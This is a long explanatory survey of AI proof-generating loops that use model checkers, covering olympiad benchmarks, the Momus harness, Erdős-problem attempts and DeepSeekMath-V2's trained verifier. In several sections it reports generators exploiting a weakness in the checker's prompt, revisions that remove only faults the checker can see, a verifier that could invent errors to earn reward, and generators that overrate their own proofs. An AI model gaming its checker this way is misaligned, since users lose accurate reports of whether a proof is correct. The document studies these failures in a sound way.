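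The evidence for the five successes is the proofs, which the paper prints in full. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also quotes a remark, apparently from the pipeline's developers, that they had spent some time checking the solutions carefully. The result therefore shows that the loop can produce correct proofs, but the developers did not rely on its verdict alone.

MathArena independently tested the published code on a second contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 94.5 percent, enough for third place among 434 human participants, compared with 57.7 percent and 92nd place for the model alone.

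Huang and Yang report from experience, without having measured the checker's accuracy, that it seldom missed a critical error and that a few more checks would very likely catch one it had missed. The five-pass rule depends on the second claim, which is true only if most misses are accidents that another check would avoid.

### The same pipeline on harder problems

Luong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a test called IMO-ProofBench from 60 problems that require a full proof. Half form a Basic set. The other half, the Advanced set, has the difficulty of complete IMO papers. It consists of 18 new problems written by IMO medallists, six reworded or altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and six from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human experts graded every answer from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro received these shares of the available points:

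| Problems | Model alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (30) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced (30) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| New problems in Advanced (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| Altered IMO 2024 problems in Advanced (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| USAMO 2025 problems in Advanced (6) | 33.3% | 52.4% |

On the Advanced set, the pipeline raised the total from 37 to 52 of 210 points. Only two of the 15 extra points came from the 18 new problems. Those problems may be harder, or some of the contest problems may have been in the model's training data. The 2025 IMO was also a fairly easy test. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* places the problems that AI systems solved there at low to medium difficulty, between 5 and 25 on the MOHS scale for olympiad problems.

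For each problem, Luong and colleagues launched up to 100 parallel runs until one returned a solution. They obtained solutions to 28 of the 30 Advanced problems, each of which had passed the pipeline's checker in five separate calls. Dang and colleagues describe this as a perfect 7/7 each time, although the checker's prompt asks for a verdict, not a mark. They also say that most of the 28 were completely wrong. The total of 52 points supports this, because it allows at most seven full-mark solutions, so at least 21 of the 28 had some fault.

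### Why five passes meant so little

If a checker passes 20 percent of wrong proofs and its checks are independent, a wrong proof passes five in a row only once in 3,125 times. But the pipeline allows many retries, and each one is another chance for a wrong proof to pass.

Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, so every proof it submits is wrong, and each check independently passes with probability 0.2. A run accepts a proof after five passes in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row or 30 checks. The probability that a run accepts a wrong proof is then 0.0056, and the probability that at least one of 100 runs does is 0.43. The latter rises to 0.92 if each check passes with probability 0.27. In the real test, the pipeline accepted a faulty solution to more than 90 percent of the problems it did not fully solve. Retries could therefore explain the number of false acceptances even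 if the checks were independent, provided that wrong proofs passed each check about 27 percent of the time rather than 20.

There is separate evidence that the five checks were not independent, so passing all of them counts for much less than passing five independent checks would. Dang and colleagues found that the generator had exploited a weakness in the checker's instructions, which all five checks shared. The checks also used the same model, and the generator had already revised the proof to answer that model's earlier objections.

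In a smaller rerun, Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline once on each of the Advanced problems with its default settings and graded the results automatically. It accepted 15 solutions, of which 14 received full marks and one received zero, and did not finish on the other 15 problems. With up to 100 runs per problem, many of those unfinished problems would have had more chances to produce five passes in a row. The retries probably explain only part of the difference between the two tests. The automatic grader tends to give high marks, and it gave full marks to 14 solutions, while the human grades in the larger test allow for at most seven.

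Dang and colleagues then gave the one wrong solution to the pipeline's checker 20 more times, and it passed only six times. If its true pass rate is 30 percent, the chance that five new checks would all pass it is about 0.24 percent. The original five passes looked convincing partly because the loop ran until it got them. A user can guard against this by sending the final text to a new panel of checkers after the loop has stopped, and counting a rejection as a failure rather than as another round.

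### Plateaus and wells

Dang and colleagues at Princeton describe two ways in which such a loop gets stuck. In a "cognitive plateau", the generator has made some progress but left much of the problem unsolved. Each new version fixes some faults but leaves or creates others, and the score hardly changes. Running many copies in parallel helps because one of them may find a rare good idea.

The score is also a poor guide for getting past a plateau, because the grader often fails to distinguish serious gaps from minor ones. A better approach may even score lower than a worse one, because its new idea exposes unfamiliar difficulties. Dang and his co-authors therefore use the score mainly to break ties and to recognise a perfect proof.

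In a "cognitive well", revision settles on a wrong proof that both the generator and the checker accept. The proof is consistent enough that the checker treats a fatal flaw as a minor slip. Dang and colleagues suggest that the feedback causes this. Each objection gives the generator information about which faults the checker detects, so the revisions remove those faults and leave the ones it misses. They compare the result to a local minimum in optimisation, a point from which every small change looks worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

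Someone running the loop by hand needs to respond differently to the two failures. On a plateau, the checker keeps reporting errors, so the person at least knows the proof is unfinished. In a well, the checker reports "no errors found" for a wrong proof, just as it would for a correct one.

### Testing a lemma and its negation

Proofs rely on intermediate statements called lemmas, and a false lemma can seem plausible inside a long argument because the surrounding text supports it. The Princeton remedy is to take doubtful lemmas out of the proof and give each one to a fresh instance as a separate problem, which Dang and colleagues call "contextual detachment."

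To illustrate the steps with an invented example, suppose the task is to prove that n(n + 1) is never a perfect square when n is a positive integer. The draft proof is: "If a product of two positive integers is a square, both numbers are squares. So n and n + 1 are both squares. But two different positive squares differ by at least 3, which is a contradiction." The conclusion is true and the last step is sound. A checker may well accept the first sentence too, because it holds for n and n + 1, though not for every pair of positive integers.

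The harness asks the model which statements the proof depends on. It then writes the first one as a separate problem, along with its negation:

- Prove that if a and b are positive integers and ab is a perfect square, then a and b are both perfect squares.
- Prove that there are positive integers a and b such that ab is a perfect square but a and b are not both perfect squares.

Two fresh instances work on these problems without seeing the draft. The second soon finds the counterexample 2 × 8 = 16, so the lemma is false. The generator receives this result and looks for the condition the draft left out, which is that n and n + 1 share no prime factor. The lemma is true with that condition, because each prime factor of ab then divides only one of a and b, and so appears in that number an even number of times, as it does in ab. The repaired proof uses this version.

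Testing a lemma's negation has an advantage over checking the lemma again. The harness records a lemma as proved only if a proof of it receives full marks and the attempt to prove its negation does not. If both succeed or both fail, it marks the lemma as unresolved. Suppose a false lemma gets a wrong proof past the grader with probability 0.2, and the model finds an acceptable proof of the negation with probability 0.8. If these events are independent, the false lemma is recorded as proved with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04. The protection is much weaker when counterexamples are hard to find. If the model proves the negation with probability only 0.1, the false lemma is recorded with probability 0.18.

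The extraction can also go wrong. In the example, a model that knows the correct lemma might add the condition that there are no common factors, which the draft never stated. Both tests would then give correct results for a statement the draft didn't make, and the gap in the draft would remain.

### The Momus pipeline

Dang and colleagues built this test into a harness named Momus, after a fault-finder in Greek myth who appears in its prompts. Four generators draft proofs in parallel. The harness sends back any draft that contains phrases such as "it is clear", with a request for the missing derivation. A separate instance then grades each proof, the generator revises it once, and the grader grades it again. The harness accepts a proof only if it scores 7/7 with no slips in three separate gradings.

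The grader's prompt has the model write an argument between several characters in a single call. Two critics list the faults, a defender answers each one, and the critics must explain why they reject a defence. The harness passes the generator only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions, to avoid teaching it how to satisfy the grader. Each question is a self-contained exercise about a concept that the proof got wrong, and it must not refer to the error or suggest a particular method.

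If no proof succeeds, the harness extracts the three most important unproved statements from a promising attempt and tries both to prove and to disprove each one. In the next round, three generators receive the results and a fourth starts from scratch. The three must treat each lemma as a hint and prove it again if they use it. The cycle repeats up to three times.

The tests also help the model find proofs. In the three examples that Dang and colleagues describe in detail, the lemma was true and proving it helped the model reach the solution. One geometry problem involved several lines through points L, U and V. The harness guessed and proved that the three points lie on a single line, so it could replace three lines with one. The method is also designed to help the model escape from a false lemma, but none of the three examples shows this.

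### Scores, costs and ablations

With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the Momus pipeline scored 67.1 percent on the Advanced problems at an average cost of about $31 each. It ran twice on every problem, and another model call chose between the two results. The jump from 24.8 percent is partly due to the newer model, so a comparison using Gemini 2.5 Pro is fairer. Expert graders still scored the Momus pipeline more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's with that model, at a cost of about $41 a problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that 100 runs of the older pipeline would cost about $372 a problem, with a theoretical maximum of $1,920. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained a model specifically to check proofs, scored 61.9 percent with a budget of up to about $3,000 a problem.

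Most of the reported scores come from an automatic grader that has a correct solution and a marking scheme. Expert graders, including an IMO medallist, also blind-marked one full run with each of the two Pro models, and their marks were close to the automatic ones. The human marks are a useful check because a pipeline that has learned to produce proofs that a model grader accepts may also get them past the automatic grader. Dang and colleagues propose treating a gap between human and automatic marks as a warning sign of this, and Huang and Yang's pipeline had shown such a gap.

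Three ablations, each removing or replacing one part of the system, help show where the gain came from. The first compared the two pipelines' drafting prompts on the Basic problems, with four attempts per problem. The Momus prompt averaged 5.10 points out of 7 and Huang and Yang's averaged 4.92, so better first drafts explain little of the gain.

Removing the lemma tests had a larger effect. Dang and colleagues reran problems that the pipeline had solved with the help of at least one proved lemma, this time without that stage but with the same number of tokens. Six problems dropped from full marks, five of them to 0 or 1. On one problem, the internal grader gave 6/7 to a completely incorrect proof, and the system made no further progress. Because the researchers chose only problems that the full pipeline had already solved, some scores might also have dropped if they had rerun the full pipeline.

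In the third ablation, Dang and colleagues gave the grader three attempted solutions from the pipeline so that it would understand the problem better. It then placed 49.8 percent of proofs in the same one of four categories as human graders did, up from 28.1 percent. But it also gave high marks to 26.9 percent of bad proofs, compared with 17.2 percent for the original strict grader, and the pipeline seemed to do worse with it. When a loop's checker rejects a good proof, the loop uses some extra computation, but when it passes a bad one, the loop ends with a wrong proof. Overall agreement with human graders is therefore a poor basis for choosing the checker.

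### How well models grade olympiad proofs

An automatic grader can look much more reliable when it ranks models than when it judges single proofs. Luong and colleagues compared human scores for 14 models, each averaged over 30 problems, with scores from an automatic grader that had reference solutions, and found a correlation of 0.93 on the Advanced set. They also had models sort 1,000 proofs into four roughly equal groups, from incorrect to correct, without reference solutions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right group 54.0 percent of the time. Averaging hides errors on single proofs, and those errors matter in a self-checking loop because it has to judge one proof at a time.

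Later models do better on the simpler question of whether a proof is correct. In tests that Naik and colleagues published in April 2026, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs that a checker accepts and the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. If both shares are 87.7 percent and one proof in five is correct, a proof that passes one check has a 64 percent chance of being correct.

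These figures depend heavily on the instructions. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and his co-authors suspect that judging each step alone made models miss places where the wider argument resolves an apparent fault. Another prompt made use of the tendency to fill gaps silently. It asked the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. No prompt was enough by itself: the strictest one led GPT-OSS-120B to identify 108 of 140 errors, while 12 different prompts together identified all but three. (GPT-5 Mini had located these errors with the help of correct solutions, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its annotations.)

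The leading models also gave the same verdict more often when they checked a proof three times with the same prompt. This consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that repeating a check adds less information.

Grading a proof on a scale remains harder than passing or failing it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and produced 48 solutions for models to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Some models were too generous even with a reference. When the most common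 of 16 marks was used, Kimi K2.5 overmarked by about two points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by more than one. With the reference material, using the most common mark improved agreement by only about 5 percent over a single mark, though the low randomness setting in these tests probably made the 16 marks more alike.

Combining models from different companies helps more, but they still share many errors. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a correct solution along with each proof and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0 percent. Rejecting every proof would have matched the human verdict 71.5 percent of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. Three much cheaper open models then judged all 1,000 proofs in the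 set. Requiring all three votes instead of a majority raised the share of passed proofs that were good from 74.4 to 85.5 percent, which still left about one in seven wrong.

Grayzel's figures also show that the three judges' errors were far from independent. The reported rates imply that, of the 659 proofs human graders had failed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 63, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about 120 and Google's Gemma-4-31B about 183. If their errors were independent, about three of these proofs would have passed all three judges, but about 45 did. Some of these cases may be differences of opinion, since a proof that a human marked 4 or 5 counts as a failure and a judge could reasonably call it almost correct. All three judges also had a correct solution to compare with, which nobody can supply for an open problem.

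## Open conjectures attempted by hand and with simple scripts

On an open problem, the checker has only the statement, the proposed proof and perhaps the paper where the statement appeared. Mathematicians, amateurs and small research teams have still used the loop on such problems, with tools ranging from a few browser tabs to a Python script. Their attempts differ mainly in who reads the proof after the last model has accepted it.

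### Mathematicians who do the last check themselves

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes using several models to check arguments. When one model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. Their objections often save time. But if they all approve, Idrissi doesn't count this as a vote for the proof, because the models' errors are not independent.

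Idrissi worries most about passages that look plausible but contain one bad step. For example, the model may slip in an extra hypothesis or apply a theorem whose conditions aren't met. It can write a lot of sensible mathematics around such a mistake, and finding it takes expertise. A system with a good record still needs checking, because it may perform differently after an update, in another subject, or on the problems that a new workflow selects. A checker's measured error rates likewise hold only for the model, prompt and kind of problem tested.

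Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI only as a checker. Over several months, it checked a few dozen published papers written by people and flagged a mistake in five of them. All five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain maps, though the theorem still seemed to hold. The student had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. In other papers, the AI found counterexamples to published theorems.

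Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55 percent of the model's flags were sound, a run of five good ones would still occur about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. The method's advantage is that a flag is quick to check. If a flag includes an argument that a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A report of no errors contains no specific objection that a mathematician could check this way.

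A clean report is also more trustworthy for a published paper than for a model's proof, because published papers are more likely to be right in the first place. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of published papers are free of serious errors, and that the checker again passes 90 percent of right proofs and 20 percent of wrong ones. A paper that passes then has a 0.95 probability of being sound, compared with 0.53 in the earlier example, where only 20 percent of the proofs were right. Good results from checking published papers are therefore a poor guide to how far one can trust a clean report on a chatbot's proof of an open conjecture.

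### Liam Price and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of them easy to state. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that people now use to test AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available chatbots produced most of the early AI results there. They included Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college before dropping out, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge.

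Price usually repeats the manual loop until he has a solution that looks workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the result. Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can, so the two use the loop to choose which proofs to show an expert.

Price became known for a result he got without this loop. In April 2026, he gave Erdős Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, as Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. The conjecture was that if every member is larger than x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

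On the website's forum, Price described the answer to Problem 1196 as a one-shot, "supposed" solution that took about 80 minutes. The model spent about another 30 minutes writing it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Problem 851 had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

People did the checking that established the result. Price didn't know the problem's history and thought only that the answer looked right. He sent it to Barreto, who recognised its importance and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had worked on the problem for years, told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao of UCLA then shortened the proof. In May 2026, the two of them, Price, Barreto and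 other mathematicians published a paper on the problem, using the same method to settle a second conjecture from 1966.

Price tries many problems, so the attempts readers see are not typical. If only two in 100 of a model's proofs were right, an expert using a checker with the same illustrative error rates would still have to read about 11 wrong proofs for each right one.

A correct proof may also not be new. At Christmas 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 and suggested that it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved without human help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. A checker that looks only at the proof cannot find an earlier paper, so a literature search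 has to be a separate step.

Price and Barreto's next success, Problem 728, survived that search. This time Barreto also used Aristotle, a tool from Harmonic, to certify the proof's logic. Both precautions went beyond asking another chatbot, and many users take neither. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to judge the output now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read.

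The pair also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This may stop a model from giving up early, but it may also encourage the model to present a doubtful argument as a proof. It is better to leave this wording out of the checker's prompt.

### A GPT-5 script and a list of 66 conjectures

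In 2025, Duc Hieu Le and Leo Liberti wrote a Python program that ran the loop with GPT-5. They tested it on 66 conjectures that Joel E. Cohen had published that year. Most concern cyclic numbers, which resemble primes in some ways. A positive integer n is cyclic if it shares no factor greater than 1 with φ(n), the count of integers from 1 to n that share no such factor with n. For example, 15 is cyclic because φ(15) is 8, but 21 is not, because φ(21) is 12 and both are divisible by 3.

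The first instance, the prover, received a statement and instructions to write a rigorous proof instead of a survey of the literature. The next instance, the verifier, received the statement and the proof and answered yes or no. If it answered no, it had to briefly explain every logical flaw it found, without suggesting repairs. It also had to reject any proof that appealed to the conjecture's status in the literature. A second verifier with slightly different instructions then checked the proof, to improve the chance of finding a flaw.

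After a rejection, a new prover received the statement, the previous proof and the verifiers' objections. Its instructions were to understand the proof's main idea and repair the proof with as few changes as possible, or write a new one if that failed. In the manual loop, the author conversation continues from round to round, but this program discarded the prover as well as the verifiers. The developers thought that a long context would make the model less accurate and that its old reasoning might keep it from new ideas. Each prover therefore saw only the latest proof and objections, so it might retry an approach that had failed several rounds earlier.

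The program ran for at most 15 rounds and stopped early after repeated server errors, which were more likely on hard problems because the model spent longer on them. It solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems in three to nine rounds each, and the developers judged all five proofs correct.

After the loop, a person was supposed to produce a Lean version of the proof and confirm that its premises and conclusion matched the original. GPT-5 was poor at translating its own proofs into Lean, so the person had to write most of the code almost from scratch. To reduce the work, the developers told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to enter any step it could find on the web as an axiom. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a certificate made this way shows only that the conclusion follows if every axiom is true.

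Le (2025) announced in *Conjectures About Cyclic Numbers* that 22 of Cohen's conjectures were settled, 16 by proof and six by disproof. The developers later also counted 22, but with 17 proofs and five disproofs. They noted that the mathematician Carl Pomerance had already settled five of the 22 in private messages to Cohen, so 17 had been open.

The developers, who are not specialists in this area of number theory, judged 13 of those 17 answers correct and two wrong, and had not yet judged the other two. Two of the 13 are proofs that hold only for sufficiently large numbers and do not say how large, so the original conjectures remain open. A third is a formally correct refutation that uses one of finitely many exceptions and does not address the main part of the conjecture. Excluding these three leaves ten answers that the developers judged correct. They later warned readers not to take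 any of the proofs as correct.

The proof of Conjecture 41 supports that warning, because it is wrong even though the developers judged it correct and recorded a Lean certificate for it. The conjecture is that for every k, the (n + k)th root of cₙ is larger than the (n + k + 1)th root of cₙ₊₁ once n is large enough, where cₙ is the nth cyclic number. This would limit how far apart neighbouring cyclic numbers can be. The proof took 15 rounds, the most the program allowed, and Le lists the conjecture as resolved.

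To bound the gap after cₙ, the model used a smooth function F that never exceeds the number of cyclic numbers up to x. It let Δ be the distance from cₙ to the point where F reaches n + 1, and correctly noted that F rises by at least 1 over that distance. The rise equals Δ times the slope of F at some point in the interval, so Δ is at least 1 divided by that slope. The model instead wrote that Δ is *at most* 1 divided by the slope, and from this it derived that, for large n, the next cyclic number is within about 7.1 log log log cₙ of cₙ.

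That bound is false. No cyclic number n is divisible by the square of a prime p, because p would then divide both n and φ(n). By the Chinese remainder theorem, there are 100 consecutive non-cyclic numbers, the first divisible by 2², the second by 3², the third by 5² and so on through the first 100 primes. Such a run exists among numbers of about 440 digits or fewer, where the model's formula allows a gap of less than 14. The same construction gives runs of any length, and the formula grows far too slowly to bound them. The conjecture may still be true, but this argument doesn't prove it.

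The number of rounds may have contributed to the false acceptance. If a proof stays wrong through 15 rounds and each of the two verifiers passes it with probability 0.2 in each round, the chance that both pass it in at least one round is 0.46 if they err independently and 0.96 if they always err together. A person could have found the reversed inequality by checking that one line, without knowing anything about cyclic numbers.

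The developers also had the program propose its own conjectures from a short description of a goal. It settled five of 14 for "improve gradient descent in machine learning" and proved five of 13 for packing spheres. The developers had not checked these proofs in Lean or shown them to specialists. One of the gradient descent theorems has a simple counterexample.

Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly subtracting a fixed multiple of the slope at the current x. An implicit version uses the slope at the next point instead. The theorem states that if cₙ is the average of the two methods' f-values at step n, these averages form a convex sequence, meaning that cₙ₊₂ − 2cₙ₊₁ + cₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ 0. It covers every convex, differentiable function, every positive step size and all starting points.

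Let f(x) be x²/2 when x lies between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1/2 otherwise, and let the step size be 3. An implicit run that starts at the lowest point, 0, stays there with f = 0. An ordinary run that starts at −0.8 moves to 1.6 and then to −1.4, where f takes the values 0.32, 1.1 and 0.9. The averages over the two runs are 0.16, 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.45 − 2 × 0.55 + 0.16 is −0.49, so the theorem is false. The proof fails because the model replaced a plus sign with a minus sign in a standard identity. The original conjecture limited the step size and started both methods at the same point, but the model's final theorem dropped both restrictions.

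### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Reports of solved problems are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, because people mostly publicise successes. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew their problems at random. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. Two models in turn filtered out those that seemed to be solved already or were not real conjectures, leaving 1,924 from the June 2026 snapshot. The researchers then drew 200 papers and took one conjecture from each.

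A solver could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Its instructions described a claimed result with a gap as far worse than an honest "unresolved". Only the unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, where a stronger model received the earlier attempts and instructions to treat them as untrusted notes. The results were:

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved | Median cost |
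|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 | $1.71 |

In total, the models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. The first pass used a weaker model but cost more than the second, because the solver read the whole paper and searched the web, making a median of 40 queries per conjecture. Jenne and her co-authors turned off web search for the later passes because the solver seemed to spend more effort on the literature than on the problem.

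A new instance of the same model then reviewed each proposed answer. For a proof, it was instructed to treat the argument as untrusted, check the conditions of every outside theorem, and look for missing cases and circular reasoning. It could fill in routine details but had to list them, which addresses checkers' tendency to repair a proof silently and then accept it. The reviewer accepted about 105 of the 125 answers (84 percent), including all 17 from the third pass.

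Unlike the full loop, this procedure never sent the reviewer's objections back to a solver. That removes one source of false acceptances, because no solver could keep revising an answer until the reviewer passed it. But the 84 percent is still only the share of answers the reviewer approved, and nobody measured how many were correct.

A pass rate of 105 out of 125 is compatible with very different accuracy rates. If the reviewer passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, then about 114 of the 125 answers were right, and about 103 of the 105 approved answers are correct. If the reviewer shares most of the solver's errors and passes 80 percent of wrong answers, while still passing 90 percent of right ones, then only 50 of the 125 were right, and the approved answers include 45 of these and 60 of the 75 wrong ones.

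For the same reason, the perfect pass rate in the third pass could mean either that GPT-6 Astra Pro made fewer mistakes than the earlier models or that it was worse at detecting its own. Jenne and colleagues acknowledge that the solver and reviewer may make the same errors, and warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

A test with a stricter judge gave a much lower success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and required a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. This doesn't show that most of the OpenConjecture answers were wrong, because Bloom had chosen the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and the models also had to write their answers in Lean. But it is a reason not to conclude that models can now solve half of all open problems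 just because a model approved about half of a random sample.

Despite the filtering, some conjectures in the random sample were not open. Models proved nine conjectures that a revision of the original paper or a later preprint had already settled, though three of those proofs contained an independent argument. Other proofs followed easily from known results. A proof can therefore correctly pass review without containing new mathematics.

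The unresolved attempts looked more successful than they were. In the third pass, the median unresolved response contained eight statements with proofs, but neither the length of a response nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next pass would succeed. One third-pass response reported that an inequality central to the second attempt was false. Still, seven of the 11 third-pass proofs built on earlier work, while the other four took a new approach.

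### Valid answers to the wrong statement

A proof or counterexample can be free of errors and still not answer the intended question. Take the invented conjecture "every finite graph has two vertices of the same degree". A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, and a vertex's degree is the number of lines that meet it. The statement is true for every graph with at least two vertices, but a graph with one vertex refutes it as written. The author meant graphs with at least two vertices and didn't think to say so.

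The OpenConjecture solvers produced answers of this kind. One refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another used a graph with a single vertex and called it a "literal counterexample". Some responses included a paragraph headed "Scope", which said that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and listed rewordings that would exclude it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the conjectures' authors often intended one of those rewordings.

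Checking the steps cannot catch this error, because every step is correct. The single-vertex graph satisfies all the written conditions but not the conclusion. More checkers don't help, even if their errors are independent, and neither does a checker that never passes an invalid argument. A Lean proof has the same problem if its formal statement leaves out the same condition.

The solver's instructions asked it to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but this was not enough. The intended conditions may be in the introduction, or unwritten because everyone in the field assumes them. The researchers had a model extract the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each conjecture, but reviews often found the extracts insufficient. The second and third passes relied on these extracts, so some of the conditions missing in those passes may have been in the paper. But the solver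 had the full paper in the first pass and still produced several of the clearest examples.

Asking separately about intention worked better than the correctness check. A new instance judged whether the authors had plausibly meant to exclude each counterexample, and it answered yes for a significant share of those from the first two passes. In one case, it said the answer probably exploited a missing hypothesis rather than refuting the intended geometric conjecture. A person using the loop can ask the same question in a new conversation, then add the missing condition and start again, though the answer is still a model's guess about what the authors meant.

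Some simple counterexamples may be genuine rather than misunderstandings, because authors sometimes publish conjectures that nobody has seriously tried to refute. The reviewing model classified about 60 percent of the approved counterexamples from the first two passes as objects that a specialist would try early. Five of the six counterexamples from the third pass required a less obvious choice. A checker can also wrongly reject a sound proof because the statement fails in a trivial case that the author never meant to include, so the researchers looked through the reviews for such rejections.

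*A counterexample to a subadditivity conjecture of Cohen* (Ibarra, 2026) refuted Conjecture 66 on Cohen's list, which was not among the 22 that the GPT-5 program had answered. The conjecture concerns numbers n for which both n and 2n + 1 are cyclic. According to it, no block of m consecutive numbers that starts after m contains more of them than the block from 1 to m. This fails for m = 31, because there are 10 such numbers from 1 to 31 but 11 from 3,929 to 3,959.

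A reader can check the counterexample with a calculator, and it doesn't depend on a trivial case. But Cohen had reported a computer search far beyond this range that found no counterexample, and a checker that relied on his paper might have rejected the correct answer. Ibarra verified the counterexample in Lean and contacted Cohen, who confirmed it and found that an error in his code had made the search miss it.

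## DeepSeekMath-V2: training the checker

The checkers in the olympiad and open-problem cases were general-purpose models, and their users could change only the prompt. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning to check proofs as well as write them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore reduce errors that persist in a new conversation, but only if the reward separates right proofs from wrong ones.

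Most earlier training in mathematics rewarded models for correct final answers. But many theorems have no final answer to check, and a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao and his co-authors note that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

### The verifier and the meta-verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests and had one of its earlier models write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap received 0. The verifier, DeepSeek's name for its checker, receives a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds and gives a score on the same scale. Its first reward was

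R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. So if the mathematician scored a proof 0 and the verifier scores it 0.5, its reward is 0.5.

This reward does not depend on the flaws that the verifier lists. If a proof fails in its third step, a verifier can invent an error in the first step, score the proof 0 and earn the full reward. The score would be right, but a generator that acted on the objection would revise the wrong step.

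DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the factors are multiplied, an analysis whose objections are all false now gets no reward, even if its score is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier graded that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so human graders might have found a smaller improvement.

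The meta-verifier's prompt restricts it to the flaws that the verifier reported. If an analysis reports none, the meta-verifier must accept the analysis, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore reduces false objections but does not directly reduce false acceptances. Its advantage is that a stated objection is quick to check, as Castillo-Ramirez found. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a verifier's reward comes from another model's grade of each analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

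### The generator's reward

When DeepSeek asked its generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct, even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made accurate self-assessment part of the generator's reward:

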